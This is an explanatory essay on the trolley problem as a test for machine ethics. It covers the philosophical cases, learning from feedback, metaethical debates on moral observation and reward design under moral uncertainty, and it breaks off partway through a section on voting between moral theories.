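# The trolley problem as a test case for machine ethics, and why it resists learning from feedback

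## The trolley cases and how they came to machine ethics

A trolley case is an imagined emergency in which every option leaves someone dead, but the options differ in who dies, how many die and how their deaths come about. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley, or tram, is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. Moral philosophers have used such cases since the 1960s to work out when, if ever, it is right to kill one person so that more survive. In the 2000s, researchers took them up in machine ethics, the effort to build moral constraints or moral judgment into machines, and a decade later driverless cars made them famous well outside the field. Trolley cases are an awkward test for modern AI systems, which get most of their abilities by learning from feedback, because it is far from obvious what feedback on a trolley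 case would be.

### Foot's tram driver

Philippa Foot gave the trolley cases their modern form in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Frank Sharp had already put a railway switchman's dilemma to Wisconsin undergraduates in 1905, with the switchman's own child on the side track. Foot's subject was abortion, and the tram takes up only a few lines of her essay. She compared pairs of cases in which the same number of people die but which most people judge differently, and asked why.

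In Foot's example, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot compares the driver with a judge. Rioters are holding five hostages and will kill them unless someone is punished for a certain crime. Nobody knows who did it, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Foot thought people would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most would be appalled if the judge had an innocent man executed. She adds that the corruption of justice does not explain the horror, because people would still feel it if a private citizen killed an innocent man and passed him off as the culprit.

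Her second pair of cases is medical. In the first, a patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug to live, and then five more patients arrive, each of whom would survive on a fifth of that dose. Foot would give the drug to the five. In the second, doctors can save several patients only by killing someone and making a serum from his body, and hardly anyone thinks they may.

Elizabeth Anscombe disputed even the easier case of this pair. In a short reply printed directly after Foot's essay in the same journal, she wrote that she saw nothing wrong with giving the whole dose to the first patient. She asked which of the five could claim that the doctor had wronged him if the drug went to somebody who needed it. In her view, the larger number is a good reason to help the five, but a doctor does not act badly merely by acting for some other reason.

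### Thomson's bystander and the footbridge

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle the trolley problem, using the American word for a tram. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced Foot's judge with a surgeon whose five patients will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he would give up his organs, and he declines. Everybody Thomson asked said it would be wrong for the surgeon to operate anyway.

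Thomson then gave the choice to a bystander instead of the driver. The bystander is strolling along the track when the trolley's brakes fail and the driver faints. He can throw a switch beside him to turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. Thomson thought it was permissible for him to throw the switch, but she did not think he had to.

In her footbridge case, the trolley is about to pass under a bridge and hit five workmen on the far side, and only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it. A fat man is leaning over the railing. A small shove would put him on the track, where the trolley would kill him and stop. Again, everybody Thomson asked said it would be wrong to push him.

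The bystander at the switch and the person on the footbridge both happen to be there, and neither is to blame for the runaway trolley. If either does nothing, five workmen die. If either acts, one man dies who would otherwise have lived. Someone who judges only by the number of deaths must give the same answer in both cases, but many philosophers do not. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 63% of the philosophers who responded in 2020 accepted or leaned towards throwing the switch, and 13% towards leaving it alone. In the footbridge case, 22% favoured pushing the man and 56% favoured not pushing him.

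The wider public is more willing to push the man than Thomson's acquaintances were. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged across countries, 81% would throw the switch and 51% would push the man. The respondents were volunteers, perhaps a third of them young college-educated men, so these percentages call for some caution. The difference between the two cases looks more reliable, since in all 42 countries fewer respondents would push the man than throw the switch.

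### What might explain the difference

The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists invoke in the debate on abortion, distinguishes what people intend directly from what they intend only obliquely, to use Jeremy Bentham's word. People directly intend their ends and the means they choose to reach them. They obliquely intend what they merely foresee. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to bring about obliquely a harm that it would be wrong to intend directly. The tram driver foresees a death but does not need it to achieve his end. Foot points out that if the man on the side track survived by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver would not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge does need his victim to die, and would have to find another way to kill him if hanging failed.

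The doctrine permits only some harms that are foreseen but not intended. Its defenders can agree that merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil are murderers, even though no one's death is part of their plan. They find it harder to say which consequences of an act count as intended. Suppose a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, and the potholers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They could claim that they meant only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was a regrettable side effect. Any sensible version of the doctrine has to exclude that excuse, but the rule that excludes it is difficult to state. Foot left this difficulty aside. She had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, but by 1967 she had changed her mind because she thought a different distinction explained the cases better.

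Foot's own proposal relies on duties instead of intentions. A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, and a positive duty is a duty to aid them. Negative duties are generally stricter. It is wrong to let distant strangers starve, but nobody thinks it is the same as sending them poisoned food. When two negative duties conflict, the agent should do the least injury possible. When the only way to aid some people is to injure others, comparing the number of people in each group is no longer enough to decide what to do. Foot tested the two accounts against each other with another hospital case, in which doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move.

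| Case | Is the one's death part of the plan? | Duties in conflict | Foot's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | No | Not injuring five; not injuring one | Steer towards the one |
| Judge and rioters | Yes | Aiding five; not injuring one | Do not frame him |
| Scarce drug | No | Aiding five; aiding one | Give it to the five |
| Serum from a body | Yes | Aiding several; not injuring one | Do not kill him |
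| Lethal gas | No | Aiding five; not injuring one | Do not make the gas |

The two tests give different answers in the gas case. The sixth patient's death is of no use to anyone, so the test of intention groups the case with the tram driver and the scarce drug, yet making the gas seems plainly wrong. The test of duties groups it with the judge and the serum, where it seems to belong. Foot claimed only that someone who gives up double effect need not let the size of the evil decide every case. She did not conclude that one may never injure one person to help others, however many they are.

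Thomson's bystander case is a problem for Foot's ranking. The driver kills five people if he fails to steer away, because he is driving the tram that hits them. The bystander only lets five die if he leaves the switch alone, but he kills one if he throws it. Foot's ranking therefore forbids him to throw the switch, yet Thomson was confident that he may.

She also showed that Foot's principle that killing five is worse than killing one does not always make it permissible to kill one person to avoid having killed five. Suppose the surgeon's five patients are dying because he carelessly gave them the wrong chemical last autumn. He will have killed five people if he does nothing now and only one if he operates, but he still may not cut up the young man.

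Thomson's loop case casts doubt on the idea that the surgeon and the bystander differ because only the surgeon uses his victim. The surgeon needs the young man's body to save anyone, whereas the bystander in the original case could save the five even if the side track were empty. In the loop case, the side track curves back to join the main one, and the trolley would hit the five from the other side if the body of the man on the loop did not stop it. The bystander therefore does need the man there. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, and thought the bystander may still turn the trolley. Awad and colleagues found 72% in favour of turning it, between the figures for the switch and the footbridge.

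Thomson's own solution in 1985 rested on the view that a person's rights limit what others may do to him, even when breaking those limits would produce more good overall. She granted that the bystander infringes the one workman's right to life and even wrongs him, and she held that saving four extra lives is not enough to justify this. She argued that it can be justified if two conditions hold together. The bystander must save the five by making the thing that threatens them threaten one person instead, and the steps he takes to do so must not themselves infringe anyone's rights. The surgeon fails the first condition because organ failure threatens his patients, while his knife threatens the young man. The gas case fails it too. The person on the footbridge does redirect the trolley from five to one, but only by toppling a man off the bridge, which infringes that man's rights even if he lands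 unhurt. Turning a trolley onto a side track does not itself infringe the workman's rights, because he would have no complaint if it somehow missed him.

This sorts the cases well, but it requires complications. Suppose the bystander can work the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. Taking it infringes his rights, yet the people Thomson consulted thought the bystander could go ahead, so she had to take into account how stringent the infringed right is. She also admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should make an exception for redirecting an existing threat and for nothing else. This is a large gap, since her account depends mostly on that exception.

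In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander and argued that he may not turn the trolley. She reasoned that if he would not turn it onto himself, he cannot decently turn it onto a stranger, and if he would, he still lacks the stranger's consent. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objected that people of flawed character can still act rightly, and that five deaths count more heavily against doing nothing than the agent's hypocrisy counts against acting.

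Consequentialists think the search for a moral difference was a mistake. They hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, so the bystander and the person on the footbridge face the same choice, with the same right answer. They then need only a psychological explanation of why people recoil from pushing. One explanation is that in real life shoving somebody under a train is far less likely to save anyone than throwing a switch. A firm habit of refusing would then serve people well, even if it gives the wrong answer in an invented case where success is certain. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) separates this point about probabilities from the deeper question of whether attacking someone and harming her as a side effect differ morally in themselves.

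In 2001, a brain imaging study by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues found that cases like the footbridge preferentially engaged brain regions associated with emotion, while cases like the switch preferentially engaged regions associated with controlled reasoning. Some consequentialists infer that the reluctance to push is a reflex that deserves little weight. The inference is shaky, because a strong feeling can be a response to something that matters. Taken at face value, the same reasoning also has the uncomfortable implication that the surgeon should operate. Not all consequentialists would even push in the footbridge case. In PhilPeople's survey, 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, but only 22% would push. None of these accounts has won general agreement.

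### From trams to driverless cars

Allen, Wallach and Smit open *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) by asking what the reader would do as the driver of a runaway trolley, and then what a computer would do. Their example is the driverless train. London tested driverless trains in April 1964, three years before Foot's essay, and by 2006 they were common at airports and beginning to appear on city metros. Allen, Wallach and Smit call these trains "ethically oblivious". But something like a trolley case becomes more likely as a rail network grows more complicated, so they ask whether a train should take into account, when it steers, that five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other.

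Machine ethics concerns what machines themselves do, while the older field of computer ethics concerns what people do with computers. Machine ethics also goes beyond ordinary product safety, such as making sure a toaster doesn't catch fire. A machine that chooses among actions without supervision has to recognise that some of them might hurt people, and choose accordingly. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, wanted machines to behave acceptably towards their users, and perhaps towards other machines. Engineers can pursue either aim without settling whether a machine could ever be a moral agent in the full sense, because their task is to make it act as if it were one.

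Designers can attempt this in two broad ways. In the top-down approach, they choose moral rules, perhaps from an established ethical theory, and program the machine to follow them. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns to tell better actions from worse ones, typically from examples, without being given a theory. Hybrid approaches start from rules and revise them.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes working attempts at both approaches. Dennis and others built a top-down system that uses a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components label each available action with the principles it would violate, and the system picks the least unethical action by the ranking. Anderson and Anderson took the bottom-up approach, using training cases that each paired two actions, one more ethical than the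 other. They described each action by whole numbers for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. They then extracted a principle from the cases using inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples.

Engineers can inspect written rules and check the system before they release it, which matters when lives are at stake. But the rules work best in situations that designers can foresee, and abstract principles are hard to connect to raw sensor readings. Allen and colleagues noted that moral theories often recommend incompatible actions, or none. A system that learns does not need every rule written down, and they thought that an approach modelled on how children develop a sense of morality might be the most practical. They wondered how reliable such training would be, though, since the process is unreliable even in humans.

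In the 2010s, discussion of the trolley problem turned from trains to driverless cars. Charisi and colleagues point out that most earlier autonomous machines either worked in spaces closed to the public or lacked the power to do much damage. A driverless car can do serious damage and shares the street with the public. In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar proposed the tunnel problem, in which an autonomous car is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar asked both what the car should do and who should decide. When the Open Roboethics Initiative polled readers, 44% wanted the passenger to decide, 33% lawmakers and only 12% the manufacturer. Popular magazines asked in headlines whether your car should kill you to save others, and the Moral Machine, a website run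 from MIT, collected millions of judgments from the public about such crashes. Charisi and colleagues accepted that choosing whose death to avoid is a hard problem, but doubted that it was necessarily the most important one for engineers to solve.

### Four ways for a machine to learn

Much of what a current AI system does comes from training. Training needs a feedback signal, which is information about how good the system's output was. Four kinds of training are relevant here, and they differ mainly in where that information comes from.

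When a system learns from labelled examples, people attach an answer to each of many examples, and the system adjusts itself until its outputs match those answers. The answers serve as the ground truth, meaning they are treated as correct when the system's outputs are scored.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and a reward function gives each result a numerical score. Over many attempts, the system comes to favour actions that score highly. Charisi and colleagues report that Abel and colleagues applied this to ethics in 2016 by rewarding a system when it picked the more moral of two actions and penalising it when it did not.

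In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into usable chat assistants, people compare the system's outputs, usually two at a time. A second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes the reward from a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer without relying on anyone's opinion. A proof checker is a verifier, and so are the rules of a game like chess, which determine who has won.

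## What learning needs from feedback and what a trolley case leaves out

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with only the rules, with no expert games and no guidance on which moves were good. The rules determine who has won, and that result was enough feedback for it to learn from.

### One learning step in Go and in a proof

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that uses a neural network. The network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start out random. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction, v, of how the game will end. Before each move, the program also searches through possible continuations. The search usually produces better move probabilities than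 the network alone, and the program draws its move from those. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The program then scores the final position by the rules, and the outcome, z, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Next, the program adjusts the network. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the quantity that the adjustment is meant to reduce:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures how far the network's prediction, v, was from the result, z. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and the adjustment pushes the prediction for similar positions towards 1. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match the search's probabilities, π, so the network gradually learns to produce without a search what it previously needed one to find. The last term penalises large parameters,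 θ, to stop the network from memorising the games it has seen.

The program can learn without having individual moves scored. It labels every position in a game with the game's final result, and over many games the better moves appear more often on the winning side. Without a score for finished games, the program would be training on its own guesses, because its search relies on the network's predictions.

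Training on mathematical proofs works in much the same way. In formal mathematics, statements and proofs are written in a language with exact rules, so a program can check the proofs. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists Lean, Isabelle, Coq and HOL Light as programs of this kind. In the system that *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes, a language model reads a formal statement and writes a complete proof. Lean then tries to compile it, and the model gets the reward for success only if the entire proof passes. The training method compares several attempts at the same statement. If Lean accepts two of eight attempts, for example, training makes proofs like those two more likely and proofs like the other six less likely.

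Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give other examples of signals that a computer can check automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests or a numerical answer matches the known one. They also warn about what such signals leave out. When they compared two DeepSeek models on factual questions, the model trained on such signals left 81 unanswered and the other left 480, but the first model was only modestly accurate on the extra questions it attempted. They also note that a program can check some things only in part or not at all, such as whether a model was right to refuse a request.

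### The same step with a trolley case

Suppose the brakes of a driverless car fail. Five people are in the road ahead, and the only way to miss them is to swerve into one person standing to the side. The software predicts one death if the car swerves and five if it stays on course. The car swerves, and the person dies.

The car has logged its speed and steering angle, a doctor can certify the death, and investigators can establish that the victim was out of the car's path until it swerved. But to learn from the crash, the system also needs a score for how good the choice was, and no instrument can measure that. In AlphaZero's terms, there is a v but no z, so the system cannot calculate (z − v)² and has no target to adjust v towards. Trying the case eight times, as with the proofs, would not help. Some attempts would swerve and others would stay, but none would receive a score.

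Ordinary driving is much easier to score. Engineers can measure whether a car kept to its lane and braked in time, and everyone agrees that avoiding a collision is better than having one. In a trolley case, someone dies whatever the car does, so people don't have the same agreement about which outcome is better.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, write that purely bottom-up learning depends on "a well-specified learning signal and a large sample". Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, reports that Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor similarly think it is hard to specify what a system that learns its morality bottom-up should optimise.

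### Two rewards that fit the same records

An engineer can always write a reward function to replace the missing number, but more than one function could serve. In an invented example, two engineers train cars for the case above. One uses Reward A, which subtracts 1 for each death. The other uses Reward B, which does the same but subtracts a further 10 for each death the car causes by redirecting harm onto someone.

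| Option | Deaths | Deaths from redirecting harm | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 1 | 1 | −1 | −11 |
| Stay | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The car trained on reward A swerves, and the car trained on reward B stays. Both have learned perfectly well.

Any penalty above 4, not just 10, makes the car stay, because with a penalty of p, swerving scores −1 − p and staying scores −5. At exactly 4 the options tie. With n people in the road instead of five, the threshold is n − 1. Reward B therefore does not ban swerving. With twelve people ahead and a penalty of 10, staying would score −12 and swerving −11, so even the second car would swerve.

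If both engineers had the records of a million crashes, including what the car did, who died and how each death came about, they could calculate both rewards for every crash but would never find a record that counts against either. This is because rewards A and B only put a value on what happened and make no predictions about crashes. Theories about braking do make predictions, so engineers can test them. If one theory predicts that a car will stop within 30 metres on a wet road and another predicts 40, they can brake and measure the distance.

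More data might still show that people in the road usually jump clear, or that swerving cars tend to roll over, and either discovery could change what a car should do under both rewards. But the data could not show whether the penalty should be 0, 3 or 10.

Moral judgments could narrow down the penalty. Someone who would accept a swerve to save twenty people, but not to save ten, has in effect chosen a penalty between 9 and 19. But that range reflects one person's views, and another person may answer differently. Engineers can train on such answers or take the reward from a moral theory. Either way, they add something that was not in the crash records.

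Another idea is to watch careful human drivers and infer from their behaviour what they value, expressed as a reward. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the inference has no unique answer when nobody knows how rational the person is. A driver who swerves may be acting sensibly on reward A, or she may value reward B and have panicked. Watching her in more situations does not settle which, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. The paper concludes that the observer needs some normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot provide. The proof is about behaviour rather than crash records, but learning from crash records poses a closely analogous difficulty.

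People decided that surrounding more territory wins at Go, just as an engineer decides to use reward A, but the rules of Go define winning. A player who accepts that she has won under those rules cannot sensibly wonder whether she has *really* won. Someone who accepts that swerving scores higher on reward A, however, can still wonder whether the car ought to swerve. Thomson, in her later work, would have granted that turning the trolley saves more lives and still said that a bystander may not turn it.

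### Rare crashes, unseen alternatives and dangerous practice

Even if everyone knew that the car should swerve, a company that wanted to teach this to a car on real roads would still face three practical problems.

First, crashes are rare. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) points out that a system that needs many examples may not learn how to respond to rare events, even when there is an objectively correct response. It describes how a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. The software apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers. This was not a moral dilemma, since the car plainly should have stopped.

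It is also impossible to observe what the other option would have led to. If the car swerves and kills one person, the five survivors might all have jumped out of the way had it stayed on course. Even with reward A, which only requires counting deaths, no one can tell from this crash alone whether swerving was better than staying. Engineers can estimate the missing outcome from similar crashes, but they have few examples to use. AlphaZero, by contrast, can return to the same position and examine what follows from a different move.

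Finally, a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. AlphaZero learned by playing games against itself, so its errors harmed no one, but a car that learned by trying both options in real emergencies would kill people.

Simulation deals with much of this. According to *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (2019), AlphaZero's method requires full access to a simulator of its environment. A simulated crash kills nobody, and engineers can generate as many crashes as they like and replay each one with the other choice. This removes the danger completely, but it removes the other two problems only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. A perfect simulator of Go is easy to write because the rules define the whole game. A traffic simulator has to predict how tyres grip and how frightened pedestrians move, and Tennant and colleagues list errors in the simulated environment among the risks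 of bottom-up learning. Engineers can catch such errors by comparing the simulator with real crashes, but there are few real crashes to compare it with.

Simulation does not supply the missing success signal. A simulated trolley case ends with the same deaths as a real one, and the programmer still has to choose which reward to enter.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, constructed a variant of the trolley problem in which one choice is clearly better, but no algorithm can always work out which. The car in the example above, by contrast, can compute either reward instantly, but neither choice is clearly better.

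### Harman on moral observation

Nobody has built an instrument that detects rightness, and in 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a reason to think that the obstacle is deeper than a lack of know-how. His chapter *Ethics and observation* asks whether people can test moral principles the way scientists test theirs. It begins with a principle much like reward A: given the choice, always prefer five people alive and one dead to one alive and five dead.

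Harman first tries the principle on a doctor in an emergency room who can save either one badly injured patient or five others. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle. In a transplant case like Thomson's, however, the principle implies that the doctor should cut up a healthy man in the hospital, which seems plainly wrong. Harman points out that this apparent failure comes only from comparing the principle with people's feelings about imagined cases. Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also do real ones.

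Harman accepts that people can, in one sense, see right and wrong. If you come round a corner and find some children pouring gasoline on a cat and setting it alight, you can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Such observations depend on your moral outlook, but all observation depends on what the observer already believes. You could not see that the animal was a cat if you had no idea what cats were.

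He argues that the difference lies in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of his thought is that a proton caused the trail, which reflected light into his eye, so the thought is evidence for his theory. If his training and expectations could explain the thought equally well without a proton, it would not be evidence of one.

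When you see children burning a cat, you think they are doing something wrong. To explain why you think so, we need to assume that the children, the cat and the fire were there, and that you have a certain moral sensibility. We do not seem to need to assume that burning the cat really was wrong, because you would have thought so whether or not it was. Harman concludes that your thought is evidence about your moral sensibility, and apparently not about any moral fact.

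Harman considers a possible exception, in which the children set fire to the cat because it is wrong. The wrongness might then seem to explain what they did, and so what you saw. He replies that their belief that it was wrong explains this just as well, whether or not the belief is true.

He also considers whether ethics might be more like mathematics, since nobody can see the number 12 either. But physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly, and nobody seems to need purely moral assumptions for such explanations. The comparison is even less encouraging for a machine, because it can get feedback on mathematics from a proof checker, and ethics has no equivalent.

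Harman was writing about people, but his argument also applies to the car. Its camera can detect a pedestrian and its sensors can register an impact, but neither can detect whether swerving was right. The engineers could ask a person to watch the footage and label the choice right or wrong. On Harman's account, though, the label would be evidence about the person rather than about whether the choice was right.

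Harman took seriously the view that there are no moral facts, which he called nihilism, but he did not conclude that morality is an illusion. He pointed out that a fact can be real without explaining any observation directly. Facts about the average American citizen do not explain anything a particular American does, but they are still facts, because we can define them in terms of facts about actual Americans. Moral facts might reduce to ordinary facts in a similar way, and Harman went on to defend a version of this view. The difficulty is saying which ordinary facts they reduce to. He suggested that what someone ought to do might depend on which act answers to the relevant interests. But in the transplant case, the interests of the five patients conflict with those of the man in Room 306, and it is hard to say what weighing them properly would mean.

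### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in *Moral explanations* (1985). He thought that people use moral facts to explain things all the time, and he proposed a test for such explanations. If a fact is irrelevant to explaining something, it would have happened even if the fact had been otherwise. For the children, the test is whether you would still have thought they were doing wrong if they had *not* been doing wrong.

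Sturgeon answers that you probably would not. Cline (2015) explains why in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that moral facts supervene on natural facts, meaning that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. For the children not to have been doing wrong, they would have had to be doing something else, such as washing the cat. You would then have seen them doing that, and would not have thought it was wrong. Your judgment therefore does depend on the moral facts.

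MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Sturgeon, “Moral Explanations”* gives two of his other examples. Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain the Holocaust, because he would never have ordered it if he had not been depraved. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly. Some people's judgments fail the test. Someone who hates children, and assumes that any child having fun is up to no good, would have disapproved no matter what the children were doing to the cat, so the wrongness of the act plays no part in explaining what he thinks.

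Harman could object that this changes too much, and ask us to keep the fire, the gasoline and the suffering exactly as they were and imagine only that none of it was wrong. We would surely still have made the same judgment. Sturgeon grants this but replies that the same is true in physics. If the vapour trail had been the same but such trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have thought he saw a proton. Moral and physical facts therefore both fail the test if we may assume that our background beliefs are wildly mistaken, and both pass if we may not.

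Critics have tried to show that something other than a moral fact always provides the explanation. People may protest because they *believe* an institution is unjust, or because of the poverty and violence that make it unjust. Sturgeon replies that the same argument would also rule out explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, on the grounds that the brain explains everything they do.

Cline has a more specific worry. The most convincing moral explanations use words such as "kind" or "oppressive", which both describe and evaluate. If the evaluation is not part of what these words mean, the explanations may work only because of the description. A realist who does not want to reduce moral facts to descriptive ones is then left with words such as "good" and "right", for which the examples are least convincing. Cline's objection depends on a disputed theory about the meaning of words like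 "kind", which he assumes without fully defending. But the objection is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply Sturgeon's reply to a trolley case, where the question is simply which choice is right.

Even if the reply succeeds against Harman, it is little help to the engineers for another reason. Suppose reward B is correct and the car should stay. If staying had been wrong, something else about the scene would have been different. Perhaps there would have been twelve people in the road. A supporter of reward B would have noticed and judged differently, so her judgment passes Sturgeon's test. Now suppose reward A is correct and the car should swerve. If swerving had been wrong, perhaps there would have been six people at the side of the road, and a supporter of reward A would have noticed that too. Each engineer passes the test if we start by assuming that she is right, which is just what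 they disagree about. They can't settle the disagreement by experiment, as two physicists with rival theories often can, because they expect the same readings from every crash.

### What realists and anti-realists should conclude

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. A realist can therefore say that at least one of the two cars has learned the wrong thing. But she cannot assume that more training will correct it, because there may be a right answer that no feedback tracks. What she should expect from feedback depends on how she thinks people come to know moral facts.

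The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes realists who think that moral facts are natural facts, which people discover by empirical methods. These realists have the most reason to hope that some kind of data could decide between the rewards. Suppose, to take one of the encyclopedia's examples, that being good is the same thing as promoting social cooperation. Researchers could then study whether people cooperate better in towns full of A cars or towns full of B cars, and use the results to set the penalty. But they would first need good grounds for equating goodness with promoting cooperation, and crash records do not provide those grounds.

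An engineer could skip this step by defining "right" as whatever kills the fewest people. Harman discusses a similar proposal, to define what people ought to do as whatever satisfies the most interests. The definition is clear, and anyone is free to adopt it, but under it the doctor ought to cut up the man in Room 306. Harman warns that people who redefine "ought" in this way may start using it in the ordinary sense again. An engineer could make the same mistake by training a car on reward A, finding that it scores well and announcing that the car is ethical. LaCroix allows that researchers could use moral dilemmas to check machines against utilitarianism if someone had shown it to be the correct moral theory, but nobody has.

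Other realists think that moral facts are not natural facts and that people know at least some of them by intuition. On this view, the only available instrument for detecting moral facts is a person with good moral judgment. Such a realist can reasonably train a machine on the verdicts of people she trusts, but she should be less confident about this than an engineer who trains a machine on thermometer readings. The engineer can check a thermometer against another method of measuring temperature, while the only check on an intuition seems to be more moral judgment.

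Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral facts, so they do not think the training data leave one out. Error theorists hold that there are no moral facts at all, so on their view neither reward is correct, and feedback can at most make the car behave as people want. Relativists and constructivists accept moral facts but think they depend on people's attitudes. They can say that a car has got something wrong by the standards of a particular community, and could in principle find out by studying that community. Quasi-realists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, deny that moral facts explain anything. They can still sincerely call reward A mistaken without expecting any instrument to detect the mistake.

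*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that if moral realism is false, nobody can score a machine's ethics, because there is no ground truth to score it against. It also argues that if realism is true, scoring still fails with current methods, because training examples are too unlike the situations models are used in. The claim about anti-realism seems too strong, since a relativist can score a machine against the attitudes of some group, even if that is not the objective standard people usually have in mind when they ask whether a machine is ethical.

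LaCroix considers an anti-realist who argues that people's answers to dilemmas are the closest thing there is to a measure of ethical behaviour. He accepts the point but says it doesn't answer his complaint that researchers often measure what people think and then present the result as a measure of what is ethical. An anti-realist can avoid this by saying what she has measured, but she still has to choose whose attitudes the machine should learn. Tennant and colleagues leave that question open and treat moral values as interchangeable parts of their methods, which the user supplies.

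## Rewards built from moral theories and from rubrics

Crash records cannot show whether a car should swerve, so researchers who want to train machines on trolley cases have to supply the score themselves. Some have written a reward function for each of several moral theories and trained the machine to hedge between them. Others, working with language models, now mostly score the reasoning rather than the verdict.

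### Hedging between two rewards

Take the driverless car again, with five people ahead and one at the side. Swerving scores −1 on reward A and −11 on reward B, which penalises redirecting harm, and staying scores −5 on both. An engineer who cannot decide between them can give each a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. She then trains the car on the average of the two rewards, weighted by her credences. If her credence in A is p, her credence in B is 1 − p, and the options score:

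Swerve: −1 × p − 11 × (1 − p) = 10p − 11

Stay: −5 × p − 5 × (1 − p) = −5

Swerving scores higher when p is above 0.6. The threshold is above one half because on A swerving scores 4 more than staying, but on B it scores 6 less.

If a colleague rewrites B in units a tenth of the size, every number in it becomes ten times larger, so swerving scores −110 and staying −50. B still ranks the options as before, and a car trained on B alone would behave the same way. But in the weighted average, swerving now scores 109p − 110 and staying scores 45p − 50, so the threshold rises to about 0.94. An engineer who is 70% confident in A gets a car that swerves with the first version of B and a car that stays with the second.

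She might reasonably reply that the first version is obviously the right one here, because A and B then both subtract 1 for a death. But they share that term only because somebody made B by adding a term to A. Rival moral theories rarely share a term like this. One might count people harmed and another count broken duties, and Kant gave no way to measure a lie and a broken leg on the same scale.

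The difficulty remains even if every theory gives consistent answers about gambles as well as certain outcomes. Those answers determine the relative sizes of the moral gaps between outcomes within a theory, for instance whether a killing is three times as bad as a lie. They don't determine the unit, just as the same temperatures can be recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. To add two theories together, the engineer needs to know how their units compare, and neither theory contains that information.

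### Trolley cases on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, showed that the units of a reward can affect the choices of trained agents. They built small grid worlds in which a trolley moves one square at each step. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns away from a group of up to ten people and hits one bystander. Their utilitarian reward was minus the number of people harmed. Their deontological reward, which represented theories that judge acts by rules, counted only harm that the agent caused, so doing nothing scored 0. When they multiplied the deontological penalty by ten, the weighted average of the two rewards led to markedly different choices.

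They therefore looked for a voting method that gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of the size of its numbers. In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network that votes on its behalf. The networks have equal budgets of votes, and at each step they can cast votes for or against any action. The agent weights each network's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to use its budget in the way that scores best under its own theory.

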